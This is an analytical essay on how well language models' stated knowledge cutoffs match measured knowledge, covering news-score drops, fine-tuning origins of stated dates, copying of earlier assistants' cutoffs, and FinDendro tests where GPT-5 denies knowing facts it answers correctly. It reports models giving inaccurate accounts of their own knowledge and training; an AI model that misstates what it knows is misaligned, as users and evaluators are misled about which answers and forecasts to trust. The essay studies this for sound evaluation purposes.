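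Many outlets report an election result, and later articles mention it again. Few pages repeat the average mortgage rate for a particular month, and that rate is often close to those of the months around it. Across the whole test, Llama-3.3-70B chose the right economic figure 32% of the time, when guessing among four options would give 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Someone relying on Meta's date would not realize that this model may not know the inflation figures for 2022. An analyst testing its financial forecasts would still take a risk by starting the test in mid-2021 instead of at Meta's date, even though the model showed no knowledge of the figures for the ten quarters in between. The model knew a good deal of news from 2022, and general knowledge of how the economy went could improve its forecasts even if it could not recall any prices.

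### Do early drops mark phases of training?

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early drop, such as Claude Sonnet 4's in February 2023, may mark the end of a training phase. But ten other models had their first drop in the same half of that month: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2, GPT-4o mini, Amazon's Nova Pro, Cohere's Command A, AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, two Llama models and two Mistral models. This makes the suggestion doubtful as a general explanation, although Pęzik and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. The last drops of all eleven models range from September 2023 to January 2025, as one would expect of companies working to separate schedules.

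Harder questions from March 2023 onwards could partly explain the shared first date, but they can't fully explain it, because the scores of Grok-3, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't drop until mid-2024 or later. The early drop wasn't limited to weak models either. Kimi K2 averaged 1.56 before February 2023, slightly more than Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged before its own drop.

The web text could also be the cause. Cheng and colleagues list January 2023 as the end of RedPajama's web data and February 2023 as the end of Falcon's. If several companies took their older text from public collections like these and gathered newer pages themselves, their coverage would thin out at about the same date. News may also have become harder to collect. Common Crawl has removed *New York Times* articles from recent dumps and stopped collecting them because of copyright concerns. Both explanations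 are speculative because we don't know what data the companies used.

Thinner coverage explains the results for OpenAI's two GPT-4o models better than the end of a training phase does. GPT-4o mini's scores dropped in February 2023, while GPT-4o's held up until October, even though OpenAI gives the same cutoff for both. If the models trained on similar data, the end of a phase should show up in both sets of scores. Slightly thinner coverage could lower the smaller model's scores and barely affect the larger one's. PELT may also exaggerate the difference, because a dip shared by all models could be large enough to count as a break in some and not in others.

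The raw scores would allow a better test. One could take a model's score on each question, subtract the average score of other models whose knowledge runs well past 2023, and run PELT again. Any remaining drop would be specific to that model and might reflect its training. If the February 2023 drops disappeared, their cause would be something the models share.

### How later facts get in

Some models can answer questions about events after their stated cutoff. OpenAI gives September 2021 as the cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's scores on news questions fell for news from that month and again for news from April 2022, which suggests that it could still answer some questions about the months in between.

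One reason is that the published date may describe only the pretraining data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers collect users' preferences between answers later, which can leak a little newer information into the model. In its description of the data for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic dates the public internet data to March 2025 but gives no date for the material from contractors, users and Anthropic itself.

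Anthropic gives two end dates for Claude Opus 5's training data. Its *Claude Opus 5* page puts the cutoff in May 2026, but according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the company collected some of the data up to July 2026, the month it released the model. The later material might be preference data with little news in it. It might also include web pages, since according to the summary Anthropic's crawler collected data until July. AIAL criticises Anthropic's "some data" wording for this kind of vagueness.

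A further stage of pretraining can have a much larger effect. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the second stage moved OLMo 2's associative year forward by two years. A cutoff date based only on the first stage would be badly out of date.

Paleka and colleagues found a possible case of late knowledge in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt giving its knowledge cutoff as November 2023, a month later than OpenAI's date, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The meeting was only announced on 8 November.

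The model may have guessed the date. As Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, the press was already discussing in October 2023 a visit by Xi, and 15 November may have been the most likely date. The question also assumed that a meeting had happened. The news test can't show whether the model guessed, because GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions about events after October 2023, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer.

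A company could also replace the network behind an API without announcing it. This should be uncommon, since Paleka and colleagues report that the vast majority of providers leave a named version unchanged after release. Still, Qian and colleagues excluded one model from their study because they could not verify which model the service was running.

Other late facts come from the system prompt rather than from training. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the Claude app's system prompt mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Testing through the API with no system prompt avoids mistaking such facts for knowledge from training.

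### What developers' dates are for

Paleka and colleagues explain that developers publish a cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that it has no knowledge of later events. For tests that need events the model hasn't seen, they recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date. The release date is a safer limit, as long as the weights don't change and the system prompt adds no news.

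Anthropic gives two dates for its models. Users can judge how far to trust a model from its reliable-knowledge date, while the training data cutoff is more useful to someone who needs events the model has not seen. The dates Anthropic gave in 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are six months apart, and those on its *Claude Opus 4.5* page are three months apart. The two dates are the same for newer models, including the one on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page.

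| Model | Reliable knowledge | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

By November 2026, Anthropic's overview gave a single date, June 2026, for all four current models and referred readers to another site for the two separate cutoffs. These pages do not explain the change. Anthropic may now collect recent text more thoroughly, or it may have changed how it decides what counts as reliable. Even the date through which Anthropic calls a model's knowledge reliable can be later than a measured cutoff. Opus 4.5's scores on news showed a break in January 2025, four months before its reliable date.

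Pages from the same company can also give different dates. Anthropic's help page for users describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 as "trained on data up until August 2025", but the developer documentation lists August 2025 as the model's *reliable* knowledge date, not its training data date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the help page does give the training data date. Anthropic's Transparency Hub described the knowledge of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as most reliable up to March 2025, while the developer documentation gave January. Pęzik and colleagues found two published cutoffs for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, March 2024 and 22 August 2024. The model's knowledge of news ended in February 2024, so the earlier date is more accurate.

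## How wrong are the cutoffs that models state, and where do the dates come from?

Published cutoffs tend to be somewhat later than the end of a model's news knowledge. The cutoffs that models state are mostly earlier than that point, and by a larger margin. Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models for their cutoffs and listed the answers beside the developers' dates and the drops in the models' news scores. Two of the models can't be compared, because Mixtral-8x22B named only a year and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had no drop. Of the other 33, 21 gave a date earlier than their last drop, nine gave a later one and three named the right month. Cohere's Command R+ is a borderline case among the 21, because one of the paper's tables puts its last drop in January 2023 and another puts it in February.

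### The size and direction of the error

Errors were also larger when the stated cutoff was too early than when it was too late. Eighteen of the models that gave too early a date named a single month, and their median error was between nine and ten months. The median for the nine models that gave too late a date was three months. At least ten models placed their cutoff more than a year too early, and none placed it more than nine months too late.

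| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Last drop in news scores | Vendor-stated cutoff | Error against the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | September 2023 | July 2024 | 24 months early |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2021 | September 2023 | October 2023 | 23 months early |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2022 | March 2024 | April 2024 | 18 months early |
| Grok-3 | October 2023 | December 2024 | November 2024 | 14 months early |
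| Mistral Medium 3 | December 2023 | July 2024 | None | 7 months early |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 months late |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | December 2023 | 9 months late |

Of the 23 models with a published cutoff, six repeated it and the other 17 gave an earlier date. The six are four of Meta's Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Seven of the nine late models gave a date no later than their developer's, so they count as late only because their news knowledge faded before the official cutoff. The other two are from Mistral, which, as Paleka and colleagues note, reports no cutoff dates.

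Models with similar knowledge can state different cutoffs. The news scores of Mistral Medium 3 and its successor, Medium 3.1, both last dropped in July 2024, but Medium 3 gave its cutoff as December 2023 and Medium 3.1 gave November 2024. The scores of three DeepSeek models also last dropped in July 2024, but the models gave September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped about five weeks apart, yet their stated cutoffs differ by two years. If these models inferred their cutoffs from their knowledge, the dates should be similar.

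A precise answer is no more trustworthy than a vague one. Both Gemma 3 models gave their cutoff as 9 November 2023, but Google puts it in August 2024, and the larger model's scores did not drop until May 2024.

A stated cutoff that is too early is a particular risk in forecasting tests. Anyone who relied on the cutoff that gpt-oss-120b states and tested its forecasts on the events of 2022 would be measuring its recall of training data instead of its ability to forecast.

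The individual errors are less certain than the overall pattern, because the paper gives one answer for nearly every model and doesn't include the wording of the question or any system prompt. It lists two answers for Gemini 2.0 Flash, September 2021 and 2023, so other models might also give different dates if asked again.

### What fine-tuning teaches a model to say

The best evidence on where such dates come from concerns a related question, what year it is now. Van Adrichem and colleagues call the year a model gives in answer its declarative year, as distinct from the associative year implied by verb tense. They gave ten prompts to Ai2's OLMo 2 models at several points in training. The base models had to continue phrases such as "Today, the year is", and the fine-tuned models answered questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" The researchers then averaged the most probable years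 from the ten prompts.

The table shows results for the smaller OLMo 2 model, which has one billion parameters. The last two rows show versions that the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

| Stage or version | Declarative year | Standard deviation across prompts | Average probability of the chosen year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage of pretraining | 2015 | 2.3 years | 4.3% |
| After the second stage of pretraining | 2011 | 15.0 years | 6.1% |
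| After Ai2's SFT | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Researchers' SFT, examples unchanged | 2023 | 0 | 47.5% |
| Researchers' SFT, examples with years removed | 2021 | 0 | 19.0% |

Before SFT, the model's answer varied from prompt to prompt, and it gave each year a low probability. After SFT it gave 2023 every time, and later post-training hardly changed that. The larger OLMo 2 model went from 2016 to 2023 in the same way.

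The training data for OLMo 2 ends in December 2023, so the fine-tuned model's answer looks right. But 2023 is also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples, so the model could have learned either to report where its own knowledge ends or to repeat the year from the examples.

To separate the two explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues made eight copies of the fine-tuning data and shifted the four-digit numbers in each, including the years, by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. They then fine-tuned the same base model on each copy. Seven of the models gave exactly the shifted year, including 1988 and 2223, and the eighth gave 2030 where the shift implied 2029. Five of the eight failed to name a year for at least one of the ten prompts, but the years they did name were almost always the shifted one. A model relying on what it learned in pretraining would hardly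 give 1988, so the dates must have come from the fine-tuning examples.

For the version without years, the researchers deleted every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model still gave 2021 for all nine prompts that it answered with a year, though it gave that year a much lower probability. Learning to answer questions was evidently enough to make the replies agree, but not to produce 2023.

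The source of the 2021 date is unclear, but it may be the second stage of pretraining. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports that this stage already included instruction examples, some from the Tülu 3 collection that Ai2 later used for SFT. Before fine-tuning began, the model may therefore have been trained on assistant-style text that mentioned specific years.

All these runs concern the current year, and a model can state a current year and a cutoff that are inconsistent. Applying the result to stated cutoffs is therefore an inference, but it seems safe because a cutoff is also a short fact about the Assistant that fine-tuning examples can contain.

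#### Looking for the year inside the network

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to find which parts of the larger OLMo 2 model produce the declarative year. The model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and another step, called the MLP, processes each token separately. The researchers performed knockouts, setting the output of one of these steps to zero for one token and five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much the answer changed.

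OLMo 2 writes a year as two tokens, such as "202" and "3", and the test looked only at the first. The measure was the lead that the model's preferred prefix had over all the other year prefixes together:

lead = P(preferred prefix) − Σ P(every other year prefix)

effect of a knockout = | lead after − lead before |

Suppose the model initially assigns "202" a probability of 0.7 and the other prefixes a combined 0.1, for a lead of 0.6. If a knockout changes these to 0.4 and 0.3, the lead falls to 0.1, so the effect is 0.5. A large effect means that the disabled part helped to produce the year.

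The researchers asked for either the year or today's date, phrasing each request as a question or as a label to complete ("Current year:"). They used ten variants of each of these four forms. The same parts of the network mattered fairly consistently within a form, but the important tokens and layers changed between forms. The first token of the prompt often had the most influence even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is. In the verb-tense task, by contrast, the effects centred on the tokens of the year itself.

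If the network retrieved a single stored fact about the present, the same parts should matter however the question was asked. The result is therefore consistent with the model having learned its reply separately for different kinds of question, but it is weaker evidence than the shifted years. It comes from one model, and a test that disables five layers at a time could miss a mechanism spread over many layers. The test also covers only the decade, so it can't show how the model arrives at 2023 rather than 2021.

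### Dates supplied in the prompt

A model can also read its cutoff from text placed before the conversation. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a guide to the model's prompt format, shows a system message that begins with "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023", followed by today's date. Llama 3.2 uses the same format. This is probably why the Llama 3 models repeat Meta's date so accurately.

This isn't certain, because the date might also be in the weights. Some of Meta's examples leave out both lines, so a Llama model's prompt doesn't always include the date. Asking for the cutoff once with the line removed and once with a different date in it would settle this, but Pęzik and colleagues report no such test.

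The standard system message that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models has a similar line, which gives the cutoff as 2024-06. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, also gives June 2024, a month earlier than the date in Pęzik and colleagues' table. Yet both gpt-oss models gave September 2021 when they asked. It seems more likely that the line was missing from the prompt than that the models contradicted it, since repeating a date from the prompt is easy. If so, the models learned the September 2021 date in training, and the system message normally overrides it.

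#### Users' reports about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

A date in the prompt can be wrong too. In 2026, users of OpenAI's developer forum reported that two newer models gave June 2024 as their cutoff. Only a few people reported this, so the reports don't show how common the answer was.

In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reports that GPT-5.4, used through the API, gave 2024-06 as its cutoff, attributed the date to its system prompt and declined to state later facts reliably. OpenAI, dmarkin believes, adds its own system prompt to API requests before anything the developer writes. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.4*, gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. Someone who replied to the post reproduced the wrong date, and another user had got news up to June 2025 from the model without a web search. The model's knowledge therefore seems to extend about a year past the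 date it gives.

Part of the evidence for the hidden prompt is the model's own output. Models can repeat text in their context much better than they can describe their training, but they can also invent a system prompt. The published message for gpt-oss makes the claim more believable because it contains the same date in the same format. OpenAI might have carried an old line over to a new model, though it has not confirmed this.

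OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5.5*, gives the model's cutoff as 1 December 2025. In the thread *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user got a cutoff of June 2024 from the ordinary chat site and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but August 2025 from the chat site for business customers. The user suspected that OpenAI was secretly sending the questions to an older model, and cited as evidence that the model named GPT-4o, from May 2024, as the latest OpenAI model it knew. Another user asked GPT-5.5 for recent news of the war in Ukraine and received an account that stopped in late June 2024.

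Neither answer shows that an older model was running. A model given text that states a June 2024 cutoff may write as though nothing later had happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* indicates that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 have different base models. Users got the June 2024 date from both, so an old base model is not a good explanation either. The other answer, August 2025, matches GPT-5.4's documented cutoff. That match could come from a leftover line of text or from a different model behind the business site.

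A reply signed "Mark G." acknowledged the mismatch and promised an update after hearing back from an internal team. It listed three possible causes without saying which was right: an outdated self-report, questions being routed between models, or inconsistent documentation or interface text. Someone else in the thread asked GPT-5.5 why old cutoff dates persist in new models and received a long, plausible essay on training practices. Like the stated date, that answer is unreliable because the model has no record of how OpenAI trained it.

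### Dates copied from earlier assistants

Models from unrelated companies state the same few cutoff dates. Five of the models tested by Pęzik and colleagues gave September 2021, which is OpenAI's published cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These included OpenChat 3.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave it as one of two answers. Six gave October 2023, OpenAI's published cutoff for GPT-4o: Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral's Ministral 8B, Grok-3, Grok-4 and GPT-4o itself.

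October 2023 is the correct date for GPT-4o. The other five models that gave it had their last drops between January 2023 and January 2025, so similar training data can't explain why they agree. Imitation is a better explanation, and it could happen in two ways. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations on the web, and a model can learn from them in pretraining how an assistant describes itself. Developers also use existing assistants to write fine-tuning examples, which can teach a new model to repeat the older assistant's cutoff.

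Ai2 found such sentences in its fine-tuning data when it prepared the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and it removed the examples that contained them. The cutoff dates were left over from generating the data with other models. They appeared in SFT examples and in preferred responses in the preference data, so post-training would have rewarded them. Ai2 doesn't give the dates or the number of examples, or report whether removing the examples changed what the model said about its cutoff.

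In the van Adrichem study, the one-billion-parameter and seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models both gave 2023 as the current year. Ai2 had fine-tuned the smaller model on the cleaned collection and the larger one on an earlier collection. A model can therefore settle on a year from the other years in its examples, without explicit cutoff statements. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and were again asked for the current year, not their cutoff.

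#### An experiment on inherited doubt about the date

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* comes closest to a controlled test of imitation, though it studies a different symptom. Gemini models sometimes doubt that the year is 2026. The researchers gave the models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and had another model judge how often the reply, or the reasoning before it, expressed doubt.

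They fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the data for OLMo 3, a successor to OLMo 2. Every run used the same prompts, but the answers came from different teachers, the models whose answers the student learns to imitate. The student doubted the date when it was trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on the original OLMo answers, which came from two other companies' models. Results with two more teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, were similar: the more the teacher doubted the date, the more the student did. Since the base model and the prompts never changed, the doubt must have come from the answers.

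The researchers then looked for the answers that caused the doubt. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Gemini's answers for only those prompts were enough to produce the doubt, and using OLMo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, the doubt remained almost unchanged.

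This result suggests that Ai2's kind of cleaning may not be enough. Deleting every sentence about a cutoff doesn't teach the model what to answer, so it may give whatever answer fits the rest of the teacher's style. Replacing the sentences with correct ones should work better. However, the result is about doubting a document's date, which is different from misstating a cutoff, and Google DeepMind describes the work as informal. The claim that a particular model's "September 2021" came from ChatGPT's sentences is still based on the recurring dates, and no experiment described here has traced it.

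### Why training doesn't correct the date

None of the usual training steps compares the cutoff a model states with the knowledge in its weights. The pretraining text was written before the model was finished, so it can't include the date that model's data ends, and any cutoffs in it belong to earlier assistants.

Supervised fine-tuning could supply the right date, but only if somebody puts it in the examples. For an example in which the Assistant answers "September 2021", the quantity that training reduces is

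loss = −log P("September 2021" | the question)

If the model gives the answer "September 2021" a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3. At 90% it is about 0.1. Training lowers the loss, so it makes the model more confident of September 2021 even if the model can describe the events of 2023 in detail, because the calculation doesn't include the true end of the training data.

Preference training has a similar gap. A person or model comparing two responses would have to know the right cutoff to mark down a wrong one. A confident, familiar-sounding date may well go unnoticed, and some of the preferred responses in Ai2's preference data do contain leftover dates. Reinforcement learning could in principle reward a correct date, but for OLMo 2 32B, Ai2 used mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check the model has followed. Neither kind of task depends on the model's cutoff.

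Old web pages, the outputs of earlier assistants and reused prompt lines all date from before the new model was finished, so a wrong date that comes from one of them will nearly always be too early. This helps explain why none of the 23 models with a published cutoff gave a date later than its developer's.

By the time post-training starts, a developer normally knows when its pretraining data ends and can write that date into the training examples or the system prompt. The Llama models and GPT-4o show that a model can give the official date. But the developer has to update the date for every new model, and examples reused from the previous model can bring the old date back. Even with the right date in place, the model would only repeat the official cutoff, which for Llama 3.1 8B is nine months later than the measured one. To teach a model its effective cutoff, the developer would first have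 to measure it with dated questions and then add the result to the training data.

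## Why do models deny knowing facts they answer correctly?

Qian and colleagues used their financial benchmark, FinDendro, to test whether models can judge their knowledge of individual facts, which a model might do well even if it gives the wrong cutoff date. The benchmark records both whether a model can pick out a fact and whether it claims to know it. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, often chose the right value while denying that it knew it.

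### How FinDendro pairs answers with claims

FinDendro's 2,226 dated American facts consist of 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. One of the economic figures is the annual inflation rate for June 2023, which was 3.0%. A plain question about this rate has four options, 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.

In a separate conversation, the model gets a recall question about the same figure. This question has eight options because each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess after "I do not know this value". If the model chooses 3.0% on the plain question and a "do not know" option on the recall question, FinDendro counts this as a fact that the model answers correctly but denies knowing. FinDendro always measures accuracy on the plain question, so the model's claim about whether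 it knows the value cannot affect it.

A model that repeated May's figure of 4.0% would choose 3.4% and be wrong, so this item is one of the 1,340 controlled facts that Qian and colleagues use to measure knowledge.

### Results by model

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts. The difference overstates how much knowledge it denied, because the two percentages cover different sets of facts and a model that knew nothing would still get about 27% right by guessing.

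The table below adjusts for both problems. The claim rates in its last column come from the researchers' counts of denied facts before and after the end of each model's knowledge. The estimated share known assumes that a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know:

accuracy = share known + 0.27 × (1 − share known)

| Model | Correct, controlled facts | Estimated share known | Claims to know, all facts | Claims to know, controlled facts |
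|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | about 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | about 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | about 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | about 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 14% | 69% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | Not reported |

After these adjustments, only GPT-5 clearly knows considerably more than it claims to. Qian and colleagues conclude the same about DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, but those two models claim to know about as many facts as they seem to know. Llama-3.3-70B claims to know more than twice as many facts as it seems to, and the small Qwen models claim to know far more than they do.

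A model can claim to know about as many facts as it actually knows but still be wrong about which ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly on 65% of the facts it claimed to know and 48% of those it denied knowing, so its claims were only a weak guide to which facts it knew. GPT-4o's claims were a much better guide, with rates of 83% and 34%. GPT-5's rates were 95% and 61%, so its claims to know a fact were far more reliable than its denials.

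Part of each difference arises because models know less, and claim to know less, about recent months. Comparing claimed and denied facts from the same period leaves a difference of 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama-3.3-70B, 18 for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. All four are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the claims carry some information about whether a model knows a particular fact. The remaining difference for Qwen3-8B, 6 points, could be due to chance.

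### Are the correct answers only lucky guesses?

One correct answer to a four-option question, such as GPT-5's guess at Chevron's share price, proves little. But if GPT-5 was only guessing about the facts it denied knowing, it should be equally accurate on facts from before and after its knowledge cutoff. The researchers made this comparison, using the cutoff they had estimated from each model's accuracy.

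| Model | Share of earlier facts denied | Correct on denied facts, before the cutoff | Correct on denied facts, after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 37% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22% | 31% | 27% |

GPT-5 denied knowing roughly 510 controlled facts from before its cutoff. If it had guessed these as accurately as it guessed later facts, it would have got about 170 right, but it got more than 380. Allowing for lucky guesses, it seems to have had usable knowledge of about 63% of the earlier facts it denied. The same calculation gives 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 7% for GPT-4o and 5% for Llama-3.3-70B. The last two estimates rest on differences small enough to be chance, so those models' denials may have been almost entirely accurate.

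An analyst may want to test a model's forecasts only on facts that the model doesn't know. Keeping only the facts that GPT-5 denies knowing would leave a set on which it was right three times out of four. The same filter would remove most of the facts that Llama-3.3-70B knows, but it would also discard 78% of the data from before the model's cutoff.

### Share prices and interest-rate decisions

Most of the hidden knowledge concerns share prices. GPT-5 chose the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 49% and claimed to know 2%. GPT-4o was right on 33% and claimed to know none, but guessing among four prices would be right 25% of the time, so it had little knowledge to deny.

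For Federal Reserve decisions, all four models' claims to know the answer matched their accuracy much more closely. The rate of these claims ranged from 4 percentage points below accuracy to 16 points above it. Federal Reserve decisions receive far wider coverage than a stock price such as Intel's 55.51 at the end of January 2021, which GPT-5 chose correctly while denying that it knew the price.

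Llama-3.3-70B, however, claimed to know 53% of economic figures and chose the right value for only 32%. A model can therefore deny knowing facts of one kind and overstate its knowledge of another, which an overall claim rate would hide.

### When the claims stop

Qian and colleagues define a model's claim boundary as the last quarter in which the model still claims knowledge at more than half its 2015–2020 rate.

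| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q3 | October 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2024 Q3 | 2024 Q4 | July 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 2023 Q1 | 2023 Q2 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2021 Q2 | 2023 Q1 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge in the same quarter that its knowledge ended, even though it had denied knowing nearly half of the earlier facts. This is possible because the boundary depends on when a model's claims fall, however many it made before. GPT-5's claims were therefore a good guide to when its knowledge ended but a poor guide to which earlier facts it knew.

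Llama-3.3-70B's claims of knowledge extended seven quarters past the point where it stopped recalling the figures accurately. This gap stayed at six to seven quarters when the researchers changed the thresholds. GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, so its boundary is much less certain.

Llama's claims to know facts may have depended on its general familiarity with a period. The claims ended in the first quarter of 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues found that its news scores first dropped in February 2023. A model that has read a lot about the economy of 2022 might claim to know that year's inflation figures without having retained them. This evidence comes from only one model, though, and the matching dates could be a coincidence.

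### Extrapolation and approximate memory

A model can answer better than chance without remembering the exact figure, for example by extrapolating a trend from earlier months. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their control removes only the simplest method of this kind, repeating the previous value.

Extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5's results. If extrapolation worked well, the model should also have done well on the months just after its cutoff, but its accuracy on all the later facts it denied knowing was only 33%. The test is imperfect because those facts run into 2026, and predictions from a trend become less reliable as the trend gets older.

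Approximate memory is harder to rule out. If the date in question falls in a month before the model's cutoff, the model may remember what happened both before and after that date. Suppose the four share prices to choose from are about $3 apart. A model that remembers the right one to within $1.50 can pick it out without knowing the exact figure. It could then accurately deny knowing "this value" and still choose correctly.

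If GPT-5 knew only the approximate price, its denials would be more accurate, but that wouldn't help the analyst, because approximate knowledge can also improve a supposed forecast. A follow-up test could offer prices that are much closer together. If accuracy fell sharply, the model probably knew only the approximate price.

### Refusal after a learned date

Post-training could also teach a model to refuse questions about events after a certain date, even if its pretraining covered them, as Pęzik and colleagues warn. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for producing this kind of training data, using questions about invented events, some of them dated after a stated cutoff of December 2035. For those, the preferred response says the model cannot answer because the event is after the cutoff, while the rejected response invents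 an answer with full confidence. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to refuse based on an event's date, even if it knew about the event.

Comparing the cutoff that models state with their refusals on the news questions can show whether they refuse according to that date. Claude Sonnet 4 also had an earlier drop, so its row gives two rates for the period before its last drop.

| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Drop in news scores | Refusals before | Refusals after |
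|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | October or November 2023 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | September 2023 | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | November 2023 | January 2024 | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | December 2024 | 28.7%, then 46.8% | 95.1% |

Refusals by gpt-oss-120b and Grok-4 rose when the models' knowledge ended, not at the cutoffs they stated. If gpt-oss-120b had refused every question about events after its stated cutoff, it would have refused about three quarters of the questions about events before its accuracy dropped, but it refused 5.9%. Grok-4 would have refused about a quarter, but it refused 6.5%. Training could still have taught them to refuse after some other date, closer to the real cutoff.

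One of Jia's results looks more like the effect of a learned date. Llama 3.1 70B stopped offering recalled market outcomes exactly at Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023, three months after the last drop in its news scores. Jia measured how often the model offered an outcome, so it may have learned from the official date when to stop answering. Its recall of market movements may also extend to a later date than its recall of other news.

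A learned date can't explain why GPT-5 denies knowing older facts. The model denied knowing Chevron's closing price in January 2006, more than 18 years before its cutoff. A rule based on dates would also affect every kind of fact from the same month, but GPT-5 denied knowing nearly all the share prices and few of the Federal Reserve decisions it got right.

GPT-5 may have denied knowing virtually all the controlled facts from after its cutoff because of their dates. But its accuracy on them was close to chance, so those denials were mostly correct whatever caused them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) raises the problem that studies routinely assume a model doesn't know anything dated after its cutoff. Measuring accuracy on both sides of the cutoff avoids this assumption.

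### Recognition without recall

A model may recognise a fact that it can't produce unprompted. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, varying the wording and reversing the direction of the question.

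GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. However, when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Reasoning reduced this to 11–12%.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. For the least-viewed fifth of pages, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most-viewed fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

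Giving models a list of possible answers helped most when the question reversed the order of the original text. Without the list, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed it. With the list, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order for any of the 13 models tested.

This fits the share-price results. A closing price is a rare fact, but FinDendro's answer options include the right number, so GPT-5 might recognise 59.38 as Chevron's price without being able to recall it. Since the question asks the model to recall the price, "I do not know" could then be a reasonable answer.

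FinDendro has no open-ended questions, so Qian and colleagues can't show how often a model recognizes an answer it can't recall. One could ask GPT-5 for each price it denies knowing, without giving any options. If it produced the right price, recognition without recall would not explain the denial. A nearby price would suggest approximate memory.

### A high threshold for claiming knowledge

GPT-5 may also need more confidence to say it knows a fact than to choose an answer. Suppose a model says it knows a fact only when its confidence is above 90%. If it is 70% confident in each of ten answers, it will deny knowing any of the ten facts but still get about seven right.

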